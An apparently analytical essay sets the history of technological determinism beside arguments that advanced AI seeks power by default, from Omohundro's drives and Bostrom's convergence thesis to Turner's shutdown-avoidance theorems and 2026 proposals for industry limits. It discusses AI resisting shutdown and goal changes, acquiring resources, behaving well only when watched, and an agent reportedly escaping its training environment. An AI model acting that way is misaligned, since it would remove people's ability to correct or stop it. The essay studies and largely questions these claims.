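# Technological determinism and the claim that AI has default behavioural tendencies

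## What the two debates are about

Technological determinism is the view, held in stronger and weaker forms, that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have argued over it since the nineteenth century. The opposing view, social shaping, is that social groups, interests and institutions influence which technologies people build and in what form. A newer debate in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, is about default tendencies, the behaviour to expect from an AI system unless someone acts to prevent it. Some researchers expect advanced AI to seek power or resist shutdown by default. Others doubt that the technology itself produces such general tendencies.

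### Two claims under one name

The phrase "technological determinism" usually joins two claims. The first is that each device grows out of earlier devices and knowledge, following an internal logic that depends little on politics or culture. The second is that when technology changes, society changes with it, in ways that the technology determines. People can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, a historian may think that inventions had to arrive in roughly the order they did, and still find that different societies put them to quite different uses.

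In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) considered the claims separately. He believed that productive technology advances in a fixed order because a society cannot build what it lacks the knowledge or the workshops to make. Hero of Alexandria had a working steam toy in antiquity, but an engine that produced power economically needed large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders. Even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Heilbroner acknowledged that he knew of no empirical studies on the question and that his reasons only made the claim plausible.

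Heilbroner was more confident, within limits, about the social effects of machinery. The hand-mill required craftsmen who could work at home and at varying hours, while the steam-mill required operatives who came to the factory and kept to the machine's schedule. But the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist, so the machinery did not determine who would own it. He called this position "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James.

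Soft determinism treats technology as one strong influence among several, which social conditions can speed up, slow or redirect. Hard determinism drops these qualifications. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Winner (1977) stated the strongest version as two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all patterns of social life, and that technical change is the most important single source of social change. He found very few thinkers who would accept this version. One was the anthropologist Leslie White, who described culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top, and held that the bottom layer determines the other two.

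There are two clear reasons why few others shared White's view. First, the hard version struggles to explain a case in Heilbroner's essay. The system of interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but took root in neither, for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and no guild tradition stood in the way. Second, climate, religion, markets and political structure all act on a society at once, and on its technology too, so nobody has been able to show that technology outweighs the rest. The same difficulty prevents anyone from showing that technology is a minor cause, and Winner thought it a mistake to dismiss determinism because of one such objection. Some still defend a moderate form of the view. In *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, the philosopher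 MacIntyre (2015) divides determinism into an "inexorability thesis" and an "autonomy thesis" and argues that both are plausible.

### From Marx to technological momentum

The modern debate goes back to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist (Smith 1994, *Does Technology Drive History?*). Marx's fuller position was less mechanical. On Winner's reading, Marx thought that people make their own history, but that each generation inherits tools it never chose and adapts to them piecemeal, rarely facing a decision about the whole.

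The French thinker Jacques Ellul made the case in its most sweeping form in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. He wrote about "technique", which includes more than machines. EBSCO's reference article on Ellul quotes his definition of it as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. *The Technological System*, a chapter of Elwell's 2026 book on Ellul, lists education, sport and parenting among the fields that technique has entered. Ellul held that technique had become autonomous and that it augments itself. In Winner's reconstruction of the reasoning, technique will expand, whatever any one inventor decides, if people everywhere want innovations, every technical field has organised workers, and there is a stock of existing techniques to combine.

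Ellul made this claim only about techniques taken together, and he accepted that any particular technique might meet barriers and stall. Winner still criticized him for conflating science with technique, for treating discovery as a smooth accumulation, and for overlooking the gap between a laboratory result and its use in the world.

Winner's own book is about the idea that technology has escaped human control, which he generally calls "autonomous technology". He took the idea seriously as a symptom but did not fully accept it, and he preferred to speak of technological drift. One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland, adopted the snowmobile because it made herding faster. They could now round up the animals in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the reindeer tame. The herds went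 wild and their fertility fell sharply, possibly from the strain of the mechanised roundups. Families who could not afford the machines dropped out of herding, and a highly egalitarian community became hierarchical. The Skolts had chosen the snowmobile but not these consequences, and Pelto concluded that neither a determinist model nor a purely cultural one explained what happened. Winner saw in the case the difference between making a choice and adapting to conditions that a new machine has brought.

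Sociologists in the 1980s instead asked how a machine comes to have the form it has. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (1984), Pinch and Bijker proposed treating technologies as social constructs, much as some sociologists already treated scientific facts. Their main concept was interpretive flexibility, the idea that different groups can see the same artifact as solving different problems, so more than one design is possible. This flexibility ends in what they called closure, when the groups stop disputing and one design prevails. In 1987 they and the historian Thomas Hughes edited a collection of such work. According to Zachary (2015), the editors wanted scholars to see invention and design as both shaped by the social world and shaping it. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, Winner granted that attention to social circumstances was an antidote to "naive technological determinism",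 but argued that some artifacts have political qualities of their own.

Hughes's idea of technological momentum combines the two positions by considering how a system changes over time. In a 1983 book, he studied the growth of electric power systems. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a commentary on that book, he found that social pulls and constraints and the possibilities of the technical material together set the course of the technology. People can steer a system while it is young. Later it includes power stations, trained engineers, and customers who have arranged their lives around it, and changing its direction becomes very expensive. Paprika!'s *Building on Momentum* quotes Hughes's phrase for such systems, "both socially constructed and society shaping". On this account, social constructivism may correctly describe a young power grid,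 and determinism the same grid forty years later. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, reports in *Momentum* that researchers no longer widely hold the determinist view, but he adds that people are clearly not free to make whatever they please.

### Omohundro's drives

*The basic AI drives*, a conference paper by the computer scientist Omohundro (2008), is an influential early statement of the claim that AI has default tendencies. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He set out the reasoning in a ten-minute talk in Memphis, and a transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

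Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, so he asked which actions would help with almost any goal. Improving its own software would help, because a system that learns faster performs better from then on. But a careless modification might alter the goal, so the system has reason to study itself and make its goal explicit. It also has reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and end up no better off. Omohundro argued that a system that removed all such inconsistencies would behave like the rational agent of economic theory. It would multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action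 with the highest total.

The alarming conclusions come from applying that rule to the robot. If someone changed its goal, it would stop pursuing the current one, so it resists such changes. It can't play chess while switched off, so it also resists shutdown. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for nearly any goal, so it acquires them, with no built-in concern for whom it hurts. Omohundro said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Later writers call the general thesis instrumental convergence, and they dispute how far it holds.

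Omohundro's argument is based on principle, not experiment, and applies to a system that already has a goal and the power to act on it. It concerns the system's propensity (what it is inclined to do when it has the choice) rather than its capability (what it is able to do). He thought careful design could generally avoid the harmful behaviours, which makes them a starting point that engineers can alter. He came close to hard determinism only on self-improvement, which he called "in some sense a force of nature". He expected a capable system to treat any barrier to self-improvement as one more problem to solve.

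### What "by default" can mean

Omohundro's argument covered AI systems of any design, including neural networks and theorem provers. The present argument is mostly about language models, and the way developers make them affects what a default could be. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the values slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, in almost any voice. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a person, another model or an automatic check scores the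 model's attempts at a task, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's inclinations come from the text, the examples and the scores, whereas Omohundro's chess programmer might have written them line by line. A score can also reward something that the designers did not intend.

EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* restates Omohundro's claim in terms of defaults, as is now usual. It defines a drive as a tendency that virtually any AI system should have "by default" unless its designers counteract it. A default is always relative to something, so the statement that advanced AI resists shutdown by default can mean at least four things.

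The claim that AI systems resist shutdown by default may be about possible goals or about training. On the first reading, most goals a system could have would make it useful to stay switched on. Omohundro makes this kind of argument. But developers do not pick goals at random, so the claim could be true and still be weak evidence about any system a company releases. On the second reading, most training processes that could produce a capable system would also make it resist shutdown. Judging that requires knowing how learning works and whether it tends to give systems stable goals at all.

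Someone else may mean only that the methods developers use today lead to this result. Researchers can check this claim by testing existing models, but the answer may change when the methods do. If a company routinely trains its models to accept shutdown, that training is part of current practice and so part of the default, whereas in Omohundro's sense it counteracts the default. Two people could therefore agree on the facts about an obedient model and still disagree about whether the default was dangerous.

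The last meaning refers to commercial and military pressure. Developers might know how to build a system that accepts shutdown but fail to do it because the delay would help a rival. This is mainly a claim about firms and governments, and a law or treaty could make it false without changing the technology. It is the closest of the four meanings to what historians of technology have argued about.

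None of these meanings implies that the default is bad. Omohundro himself described some of the drives as "positive and good". Also in 2008, Mark Waser argued that intelligent behaviour tends toward ethics by default. Both optimists and pessimists about the default have to say what it is relative to.

### Building AI and predicting its behaviour

People who speak of AI's future as settled may mean that someone will inevitably build a certain kind of AI, or that this AI will behave in a certain way once it exists. These claims are independent, since highly capable AI might be unavoidable but harmless, or dangerous by default but avoidable. Anyone who argues that disaster is inevitable needs to establish both claims and also show that efforts at prevention will fail.

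The claim that someone will inevitably build a given kind of AI resembles the older claim that technology follows an internal logic. Winner retells a conversation among German physicists held by the Allies in 1945, after the news of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg recalled telling the others that individual discoverers are replaceable, and that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot might have done so a few years later. Much talk of AI's inevitability follows the same reasoning. Ellul's theory supports it less than one might expect, because he denied that his law of progress held for any particular technique, and a given kind of AI is a particular technique. Heilbroner likewise thought that the areas in which technology advances depend partly on what a society chooses to reward. Winner's book also records a brief case of restraint. In 1974 and 1975 an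 international group of molecular biologists suspended part of their research on DNA because of its possible dangers, then decided that existing safeguards were adequate.

The claim about behaviour looks more like the other half of determinism, the idea that technology fixes its own social effects. In both, the result is supposed to follow from the nature of the machine, whoever owns it. The likeness is only partial, because the steam-mill changed working life through what it required of the people who ran it and had no aim that it could pursue against them. Much of the argument over AI and employment doesn't depend on AI having aims either, since a machine can put people out of work without being inclined to do anything. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, from May 2026, discusses a video lecture by the American senator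 Bernie Sanders entitled "AI could wipe out the working class".

In *Utopia and Its Enemies*, which Winner quotes, the political theorist George Kateb scoffed at the idea that machines would "develop a volition of their own" and attributed it to fear and hatred of the machine. Winner did not defend the idea literally. In his account, when a machine seems to be alive, people are seeing human activity that people no longer direct. That remains a reasonable first suspicion about a language model, which learns from human writing and from scores that people design. But Omohundro meant the goal-seeking literally. His robot chooses means to an end, and it would find a way around a person who tried to switch it off. No study of mills or snowmobiles could show whether an AI system will do that, because those machines have no goals to protect.

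## Does competition force the direction of technology?

A determinist has to explain why people who dislike what a machine does to their society can't decline it. The most developed explanation is competition, since a society that declines may lose ground to one that accepts. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe turned this idea into a theory he called military–economic adaptationism. He argued that competition confines societies to a largely determined path when three conditions hold: groups such as states or firms compete over a long period, new technology makes new ways of organising possible, and some of these arrangements give the groups that adopt them a military or economic advantage.

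### How selection works

Suppose that firearms arrive in a region of a hundred small states. Guns are most effective in the hands of a large, drilled army, and a state needs regular taxes to pay for one. Some states introduce the taxes and the drill. Others value their old liberties and refuse, which they can do because nothing about the gun itself forces them to adopt either. Over the next two centuries, the states with armies absorb most of the states without. People in each state argue and decide freely, sometimes against the army, but the region as a whole moves toward taxes and drilled armies. This fits Dafoe's view that determinists and their critics can both be correct at different scales of analysis.

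Groups that foresee a threat also adapt before anyone defeats them. Japan's leaders knew that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War, and in 1853 an American squadron forced its way into Edo Bay. Within about twenty years a new government had opened a railway and introduced conscription, although no foreign army had occupied the country. A study that counted only conquered states or bankrupt firms would therefore underestimate the force of competition. Anticipation also makes the theory harder to test, because leaders often cite foreign threats to justify reforms they wanted anyway.

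Selection of this kind favours whatever competes well, whether or not anyone likes it. Every population in the imagined region might prefer low taxes and small armies and still end up with neither. The theory can explain the feeling, which interested Winner, that technology has escaped control, without assuming that machines have a will.

Dafoe presented the idea that competition forces the direction of technology as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism. People produce many variants of a technology and of the arrangements around it, and some process selects a few of them. That process can be war or markets, but it can also be the tastes of influential customers or the preferences of a ministry, which are closer to what social constructivists study. The disagreement between determinists and constructivists then becomes partly factual, about which process was stronger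 in a given place and period.

The conclusion depends heavily on how strong the competition is. Suppose that 1% of a population has adopted some arrangement and that the adopters grow 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else. There is one adopter for every 99 others at the start, so the adopters reach half the population once that ratio has grown 99-fold. This takes ln(99)/*g* years, or about 4.6/*g*, where *g* is the difference in growth rates. That is about 230 years at 2 points a year and about 46 years at 10 points.

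Over the first fifty years of the slow case, the adopters' share would rise from 1% to less than 3%, and a historian studying that period could reasonably conclude that local politics explained who adopted. In the fast case, the share would already be 60% after fifty years. The starting point matters much less. If only one person in a thousand had adopted at first, the slow case would take about 345 years.

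People's choices can also cancel weak selection. If 2% of the adopters give up the arrangement each year because they dislike living under it, an advantage of 2 points never raises their share. With an advantage of 10 points, their share would still rise to about 80% of the population, even if adopters gave it up at the same rate. Anyone who claims that competition drives technology therefore needs to say how strong the competition is and over what period.

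The advantage a machine gives also depends on wages and laws. Interchangeable parts were profitable in the United States partly because labour there was expensive, as Heilbroner noted. Child labour is cheap, but a firm that could be prosecuted for using it may gain nothing from it. No authority can enforce laws on rival states in the same way, so Dafoe's mechanism is most convincing in international competition.

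### The claim that full automation is inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a much less conditional argument about AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare technological development to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but can't stop from reaching the bottom. Some of their evidence comes from simultaneous inventions and from similarities between societies that had no contact, and the rest concerns competition.

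They argue that a machine can in principle perform any task, so AI will raise productivity almost everywhere, and a nation that declines it will quickly fall far behind. They also expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. For example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of people, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job and conclude that companies will eventually automate nearly all of them.

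This fits Dafoe's conditions if the advantage is as large as they suppose. But they don't estimate how much faster an automated economy would grow, and in the calculation above that difference determines whether the change takes decades or centuries. The example of the rooms also leaves out the rules firms compete under. A hospital might keep a doctor in charge because the law requires it, even if the doctor slows the work. But a country with such a law may have to compete with one that doesn't have it, which is a harder problem for critics.

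Mechanize is a company recruiting people to speed up automation, so it benefits if those people believe that refusing would change nothing. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look closely at the company's cases.

Barnett and colleagues anticipate the objection that people have rejected some technologies. They discount the example of nuclear power, which the United States nearly gave up, because coal, gas and hydroelectric power could do the same work at a similar cost. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries developed them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They also cite encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders can't read them. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a government back door called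 the Clipper Chip, but these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. They concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that a country would wait decades for any benefit and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports the view that competition forces the direction of technology. It supports the claim that somebody will build any sufficiently powerful technology, but counts against the claim that everyone who abstains will fall behind. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan have long had the industry to build them and have prospered without them, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. A defender of the second claim could reply that Germany and Japan rely on American protection, which is a substitute of a kind.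 But then whether those countries needed the weapons depended on an alliance, which is a political arrangement.

Anyone with an ordinary computer could copy and run encryption software, whereas training the most capable AI models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which a government can find and count. After training, AI is more like encryption, because the finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

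Cloning raises the question of what could count against the claim. Barnett and colleagues limit it to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Any such technology that people develop supports the claim, but when they leave one undeveloped, a defender can say that the advantage was too small or too slow to arrive, or that not enough time has passed. A fair test would require someone to judge the advantage in advance, identify the rivals able to build the technology, and set a date by which one of them should have built it. If experts had rated a technology decisive and several rivals could have built it, but none did for thirty years, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Barnett and colleagues set no date for full automation.

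### Replies to Mechanize

The entrepreneur Luke Drago also calls the position unfalsifiable. In *Technocalvinism*, he named it after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who is saved. He points out that the claim narrows over the course of the essay he criticises. At first it covers technologies in general, which supposedly appear soon after their prerequisites, but by the end it covers only those that confer a decisive advantage.

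Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors paid for alternatives while these were still uneconomic, costs fell as production grew, and renewable power now competes with fossil fuels on price. Barnett and colleagues treat having a substitute as a circumstance that makes restraint easy. In Drago's example people created the substitute on purpose, so a society may be able to make restraint easier for itself.

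Drago wants developers to do something similar with AI by building tools that make workers more productive, early enough to compete with systems that replace them. People who still earn wages can pay for such tools, but if automation eliminates enough of their jobs first, the market for them may disappear. This is an argument from path dependence, in which an early lead for one kind of AI makes the other too costly to develop later.

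Drago has a commercial interest too. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI aligned to individual users, and he concedes that both visions of the future are extremely speculative. Renewable energy needed long public support and has not yet replaced fossil fuels. Drago also argues that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it. This argument fails because someone who thinks an outcome both certain and good has a reason to bring it about sooner, and Barnett and colleagues openly say that the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation.

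*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a self-described technodeterminist, is mainly about timing. It argues that Britain's colonies were going to become independent eventually, but did so in very different ways. Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Similarly, even if full automation were certain, it would matter a great deal whether governments had ten years or sixty to prepare for it.

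Much depends on that preparation, even by estimates from within Mechanize. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize has since argued that redistribution would let most people live far better than they do today. Redistribution would depend on political decisions, and the competition argument does not show that anyone will make them.

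Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has studied technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Such research corrects a bias, since these technologies are much harder to notice than the ones people built. It shows that restraint happens, but it is weaker evidence that people would hold back a technology with a large and obvious advantage, because they may have dropped many of the abandoned ones for being expensive or of doubtful use. AI companies are now discussing restraint over a technology they consider decisive.

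### The 2026 proposals for limits

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. In September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) warned that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". At a staff meeting the same month, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, wrote that agreement might be hard to reach.

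On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a more definite plan in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It would base shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Companies usually report its logarithm, the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures the loss on private code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers commit to stopping at a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

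On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, widened the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They also credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so they were proposing to restrain one of its effects while keeping the rest.

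Some evidence from these months suggests that competitors can hold back, at least a little. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Pachocki published OpenAI's scores while acknowledging that they would help rivals judge its position, and on 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's scores in response. But Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, so a temporary pause doesn't contradict them.

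Progress was accelerating as the companies talked. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. If negotiators started discussing a limit of 0.70 when the loss was 0.76, the loss could pass that limit before they agreed on it.

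The proposal also lacks the parts that would make it binding. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive of a first proposal, but a company that fears its rivals will cheat has little reason to observe a limit that nobody enforces.

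Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out a further difficulty: loss takes no account of the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan argued that if companies agreed to limit pretraining alone, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Dafoe's mechanism would also lead us to expect rivals to keep a partial agreement and compete through whatever it left out.

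The companies' scores aren't directly comparable either, since each company tests its models on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word, which lowers the average loss per fragment and would make the models look closer to a common limit than they are on a naive comparison. Outside evaluators could address some of these problems, and The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing them inside the companies.

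None of this yet settles whether competitors can hold back. If a company reached an agreed limit, had the means to go further, and stopped for years while a close rival did the same, that would be serious evidence against Barnett and colleagues. It would still be compatible with Dafoe's theory, because an enforced agreement changes what competition rewards, much as a law against child labour does. If the companies instead abandoned the limit once it became expensive, that would support the determinist reading, though it might only mean that they had designed the agreement badly.

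### What competition leaves open about behaviour

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that companies will automate every job, it is unclear whether the systems doing the work would accept correction or resist it. Competition selects for what buyers reward, and most buyers want a system that does what they ask, so to that extent it favours systems that people can control. A model that ignored instructions or resisted being shut down would lose customers to a more obedient one.

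Competition also rewards speed, and careful testing takes time, so a company that fears a rival may release a system before its engineers understand it. Buyers can only reward behaviour they can observe, so a system that behaves well only when someone is checking would sell as readily as one that always behaves well. To find out how often training produces the first kind, researchers have to study AI systems and how developers make them, because the theory of competition doesn't cover this.

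People could also lose control to AI systems that aren't trying to take it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". Competing firms might hand over one decision after another to AI because it decides faster, as competing states in the imagined region adopted taxes and drill. The claim that an AI system would itself try to gain power needs a separate argument about what the system is trying to achieve.

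## Would AI agents seek power whatever their goals?

Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. Philosophers and computer scientists have since stated this argument more precisely and proved parts of it as theorems. The dispute is mostly about what the theorems imply for the AI systems that companies build, because training does not produce goals at random.

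### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument in the form that most later writers use, which combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a system could be highly intelligent and have no final goal except to calculate more digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

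Bostrom named five such intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Later writers often group these together as power, since each increases what an agent can bring about. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, but most do because not filing would interfere with other things they want. An AI system could seek power for the same kind of reason, without fearing death or enjoying control.

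An agent with a modest goal might still seek more resources. Bostrom imagined an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to keep recounting them, because each count slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded and it has no other goal to pursue.

Bostrom also listed exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with access to good advice may have little need to increase its own intelligence. An agent among rivals of similar strength may find that the drawbacks of acquiring more resources outweigh the benefits. The most alarming cases in the paper concern an agent that has no serious rivals and can expand easily.

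### Counting reward functions

Bostrom supported the convergence thesis with examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of it into a theorem. The paper uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and a reward function gives each state a number for how good it is. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The paper defines the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many different reward functions. A state that leads to many others has a lot of power. Shutdown has little, because these models usually represent it as a state the agent can never leave.

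The proof works by swapping rewards between states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can go left and die at once, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and one of the fruits gets it in the other four. The same is true of any three different values, so twice as many arrangements favour staying alive as favour dying. With a thousand fruits instead of two, the ratio would be a thousand to one.

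Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this claim for environments with a certain symmetry, where the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another. In many such environments, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will avoid shutdown under most reward functions. "Most" here means most of the possible rearrangements of any given set of rewards. Seeking power is not always the best way to collect reward, and in one environment in the paper it is a detour under most reward functions.

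A small calculation shows how much the answer depends on how the agent's rewards are assigned. Suppose an agent can stop now, or continue and then choose any of three other outcomes. Its goals are unknown, so let the value it places on each of the four outcomes be drawn independently at random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent stops 25% of the time and continues 75% of the time. It continues more often because three of the four outcomes require it, not because it has a general preference for continuing.

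Now suppose that training adds 0.5 to the value of stopping. Half the time the original value was already above 0.5, so the new value exceeds 1 and stopping is certain to be best. The rest of the time the new value, *x*, lies between 0.5 and 1, and it beats all three alternatives with probability *x*³. The total probability is therefore

1/2 + ∫ *x*³ d*x* (from 0.5 to 1) = 1/2 + 15/64 ≈ 0.73,

so stopping is now best about 73% of the time. A bonus of 0.25 would have been enough to make the odds roughly even. If training had instead subtracted 0.5, stopping would be best less than 2% of the time.

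Training can also outweigh a very large number of options. Against a thousand alternatives, an agent with random values would stop about once in a thousand times. With a bonus of 0.5, it would stop at least half the time, however many alternatives it had. The theorem is correct, but it describes an agent whose goals nobody has influenced. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspected that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

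Their theorem also assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment and acts optimally, and real AI systems do neither. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour and showed that a similar tendency appears whenever changing the agent's settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. They called this property retargetability. Useful AI systems probably have it, because people want to direct them to many different tasks.

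The wider theorem covers more systems partly because it implies less about each of them. For example, it covers an agent that picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random, which survives two times in three without seeking anything. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that a reward function may not describe a trained system's goals, since reward changes a neural network during training without necessarily becoming its goal. If developers can redirect a system toward many goals, they can also try to direct it toward accepting shutdown.

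### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents will in fact pursue power.
- Many will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Even if power is useful, agents won't necessarily pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of arrest, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Agents that pursue some power also won't necessarily pursue all of it, just as most people who want a pay rise don't want to rule the world.

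Arguments for extreme risk need the claim about catastrophic pursuit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known of these arguments in 2021. As Thorstad presents it, Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. On this account, aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He predicts that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, and that this will escalate until they disempower all of humanity, which will be a catastrophe. Thorstad objects that "misaligned" covers too much. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow a government.

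Thorstad then considers whether the theorem can fill the gap, and argues that it mainly concerns shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They define power as the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that stays switched on to save whales has more power than one that shuts down, but it need not harm anybody.

Thorstad also shows that the same counting can favour something harmless. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can only do things like count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Anyone who trusts the original argument should then think that designers can solve the problem by building a big enough Dreamland. A natural reply is that an intelligent agent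 would see the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them alike. But if so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will prefer, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

In the worked example, if the agent regards the three outcomes it could pick as equally good, it is comparing only two values, and stopping is best half the time instead of a quarter of the time. A defender of the theorem could reply that the futures open to an active agent differ from one another much more than the ways of being switched off do. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to hold without any such claim.

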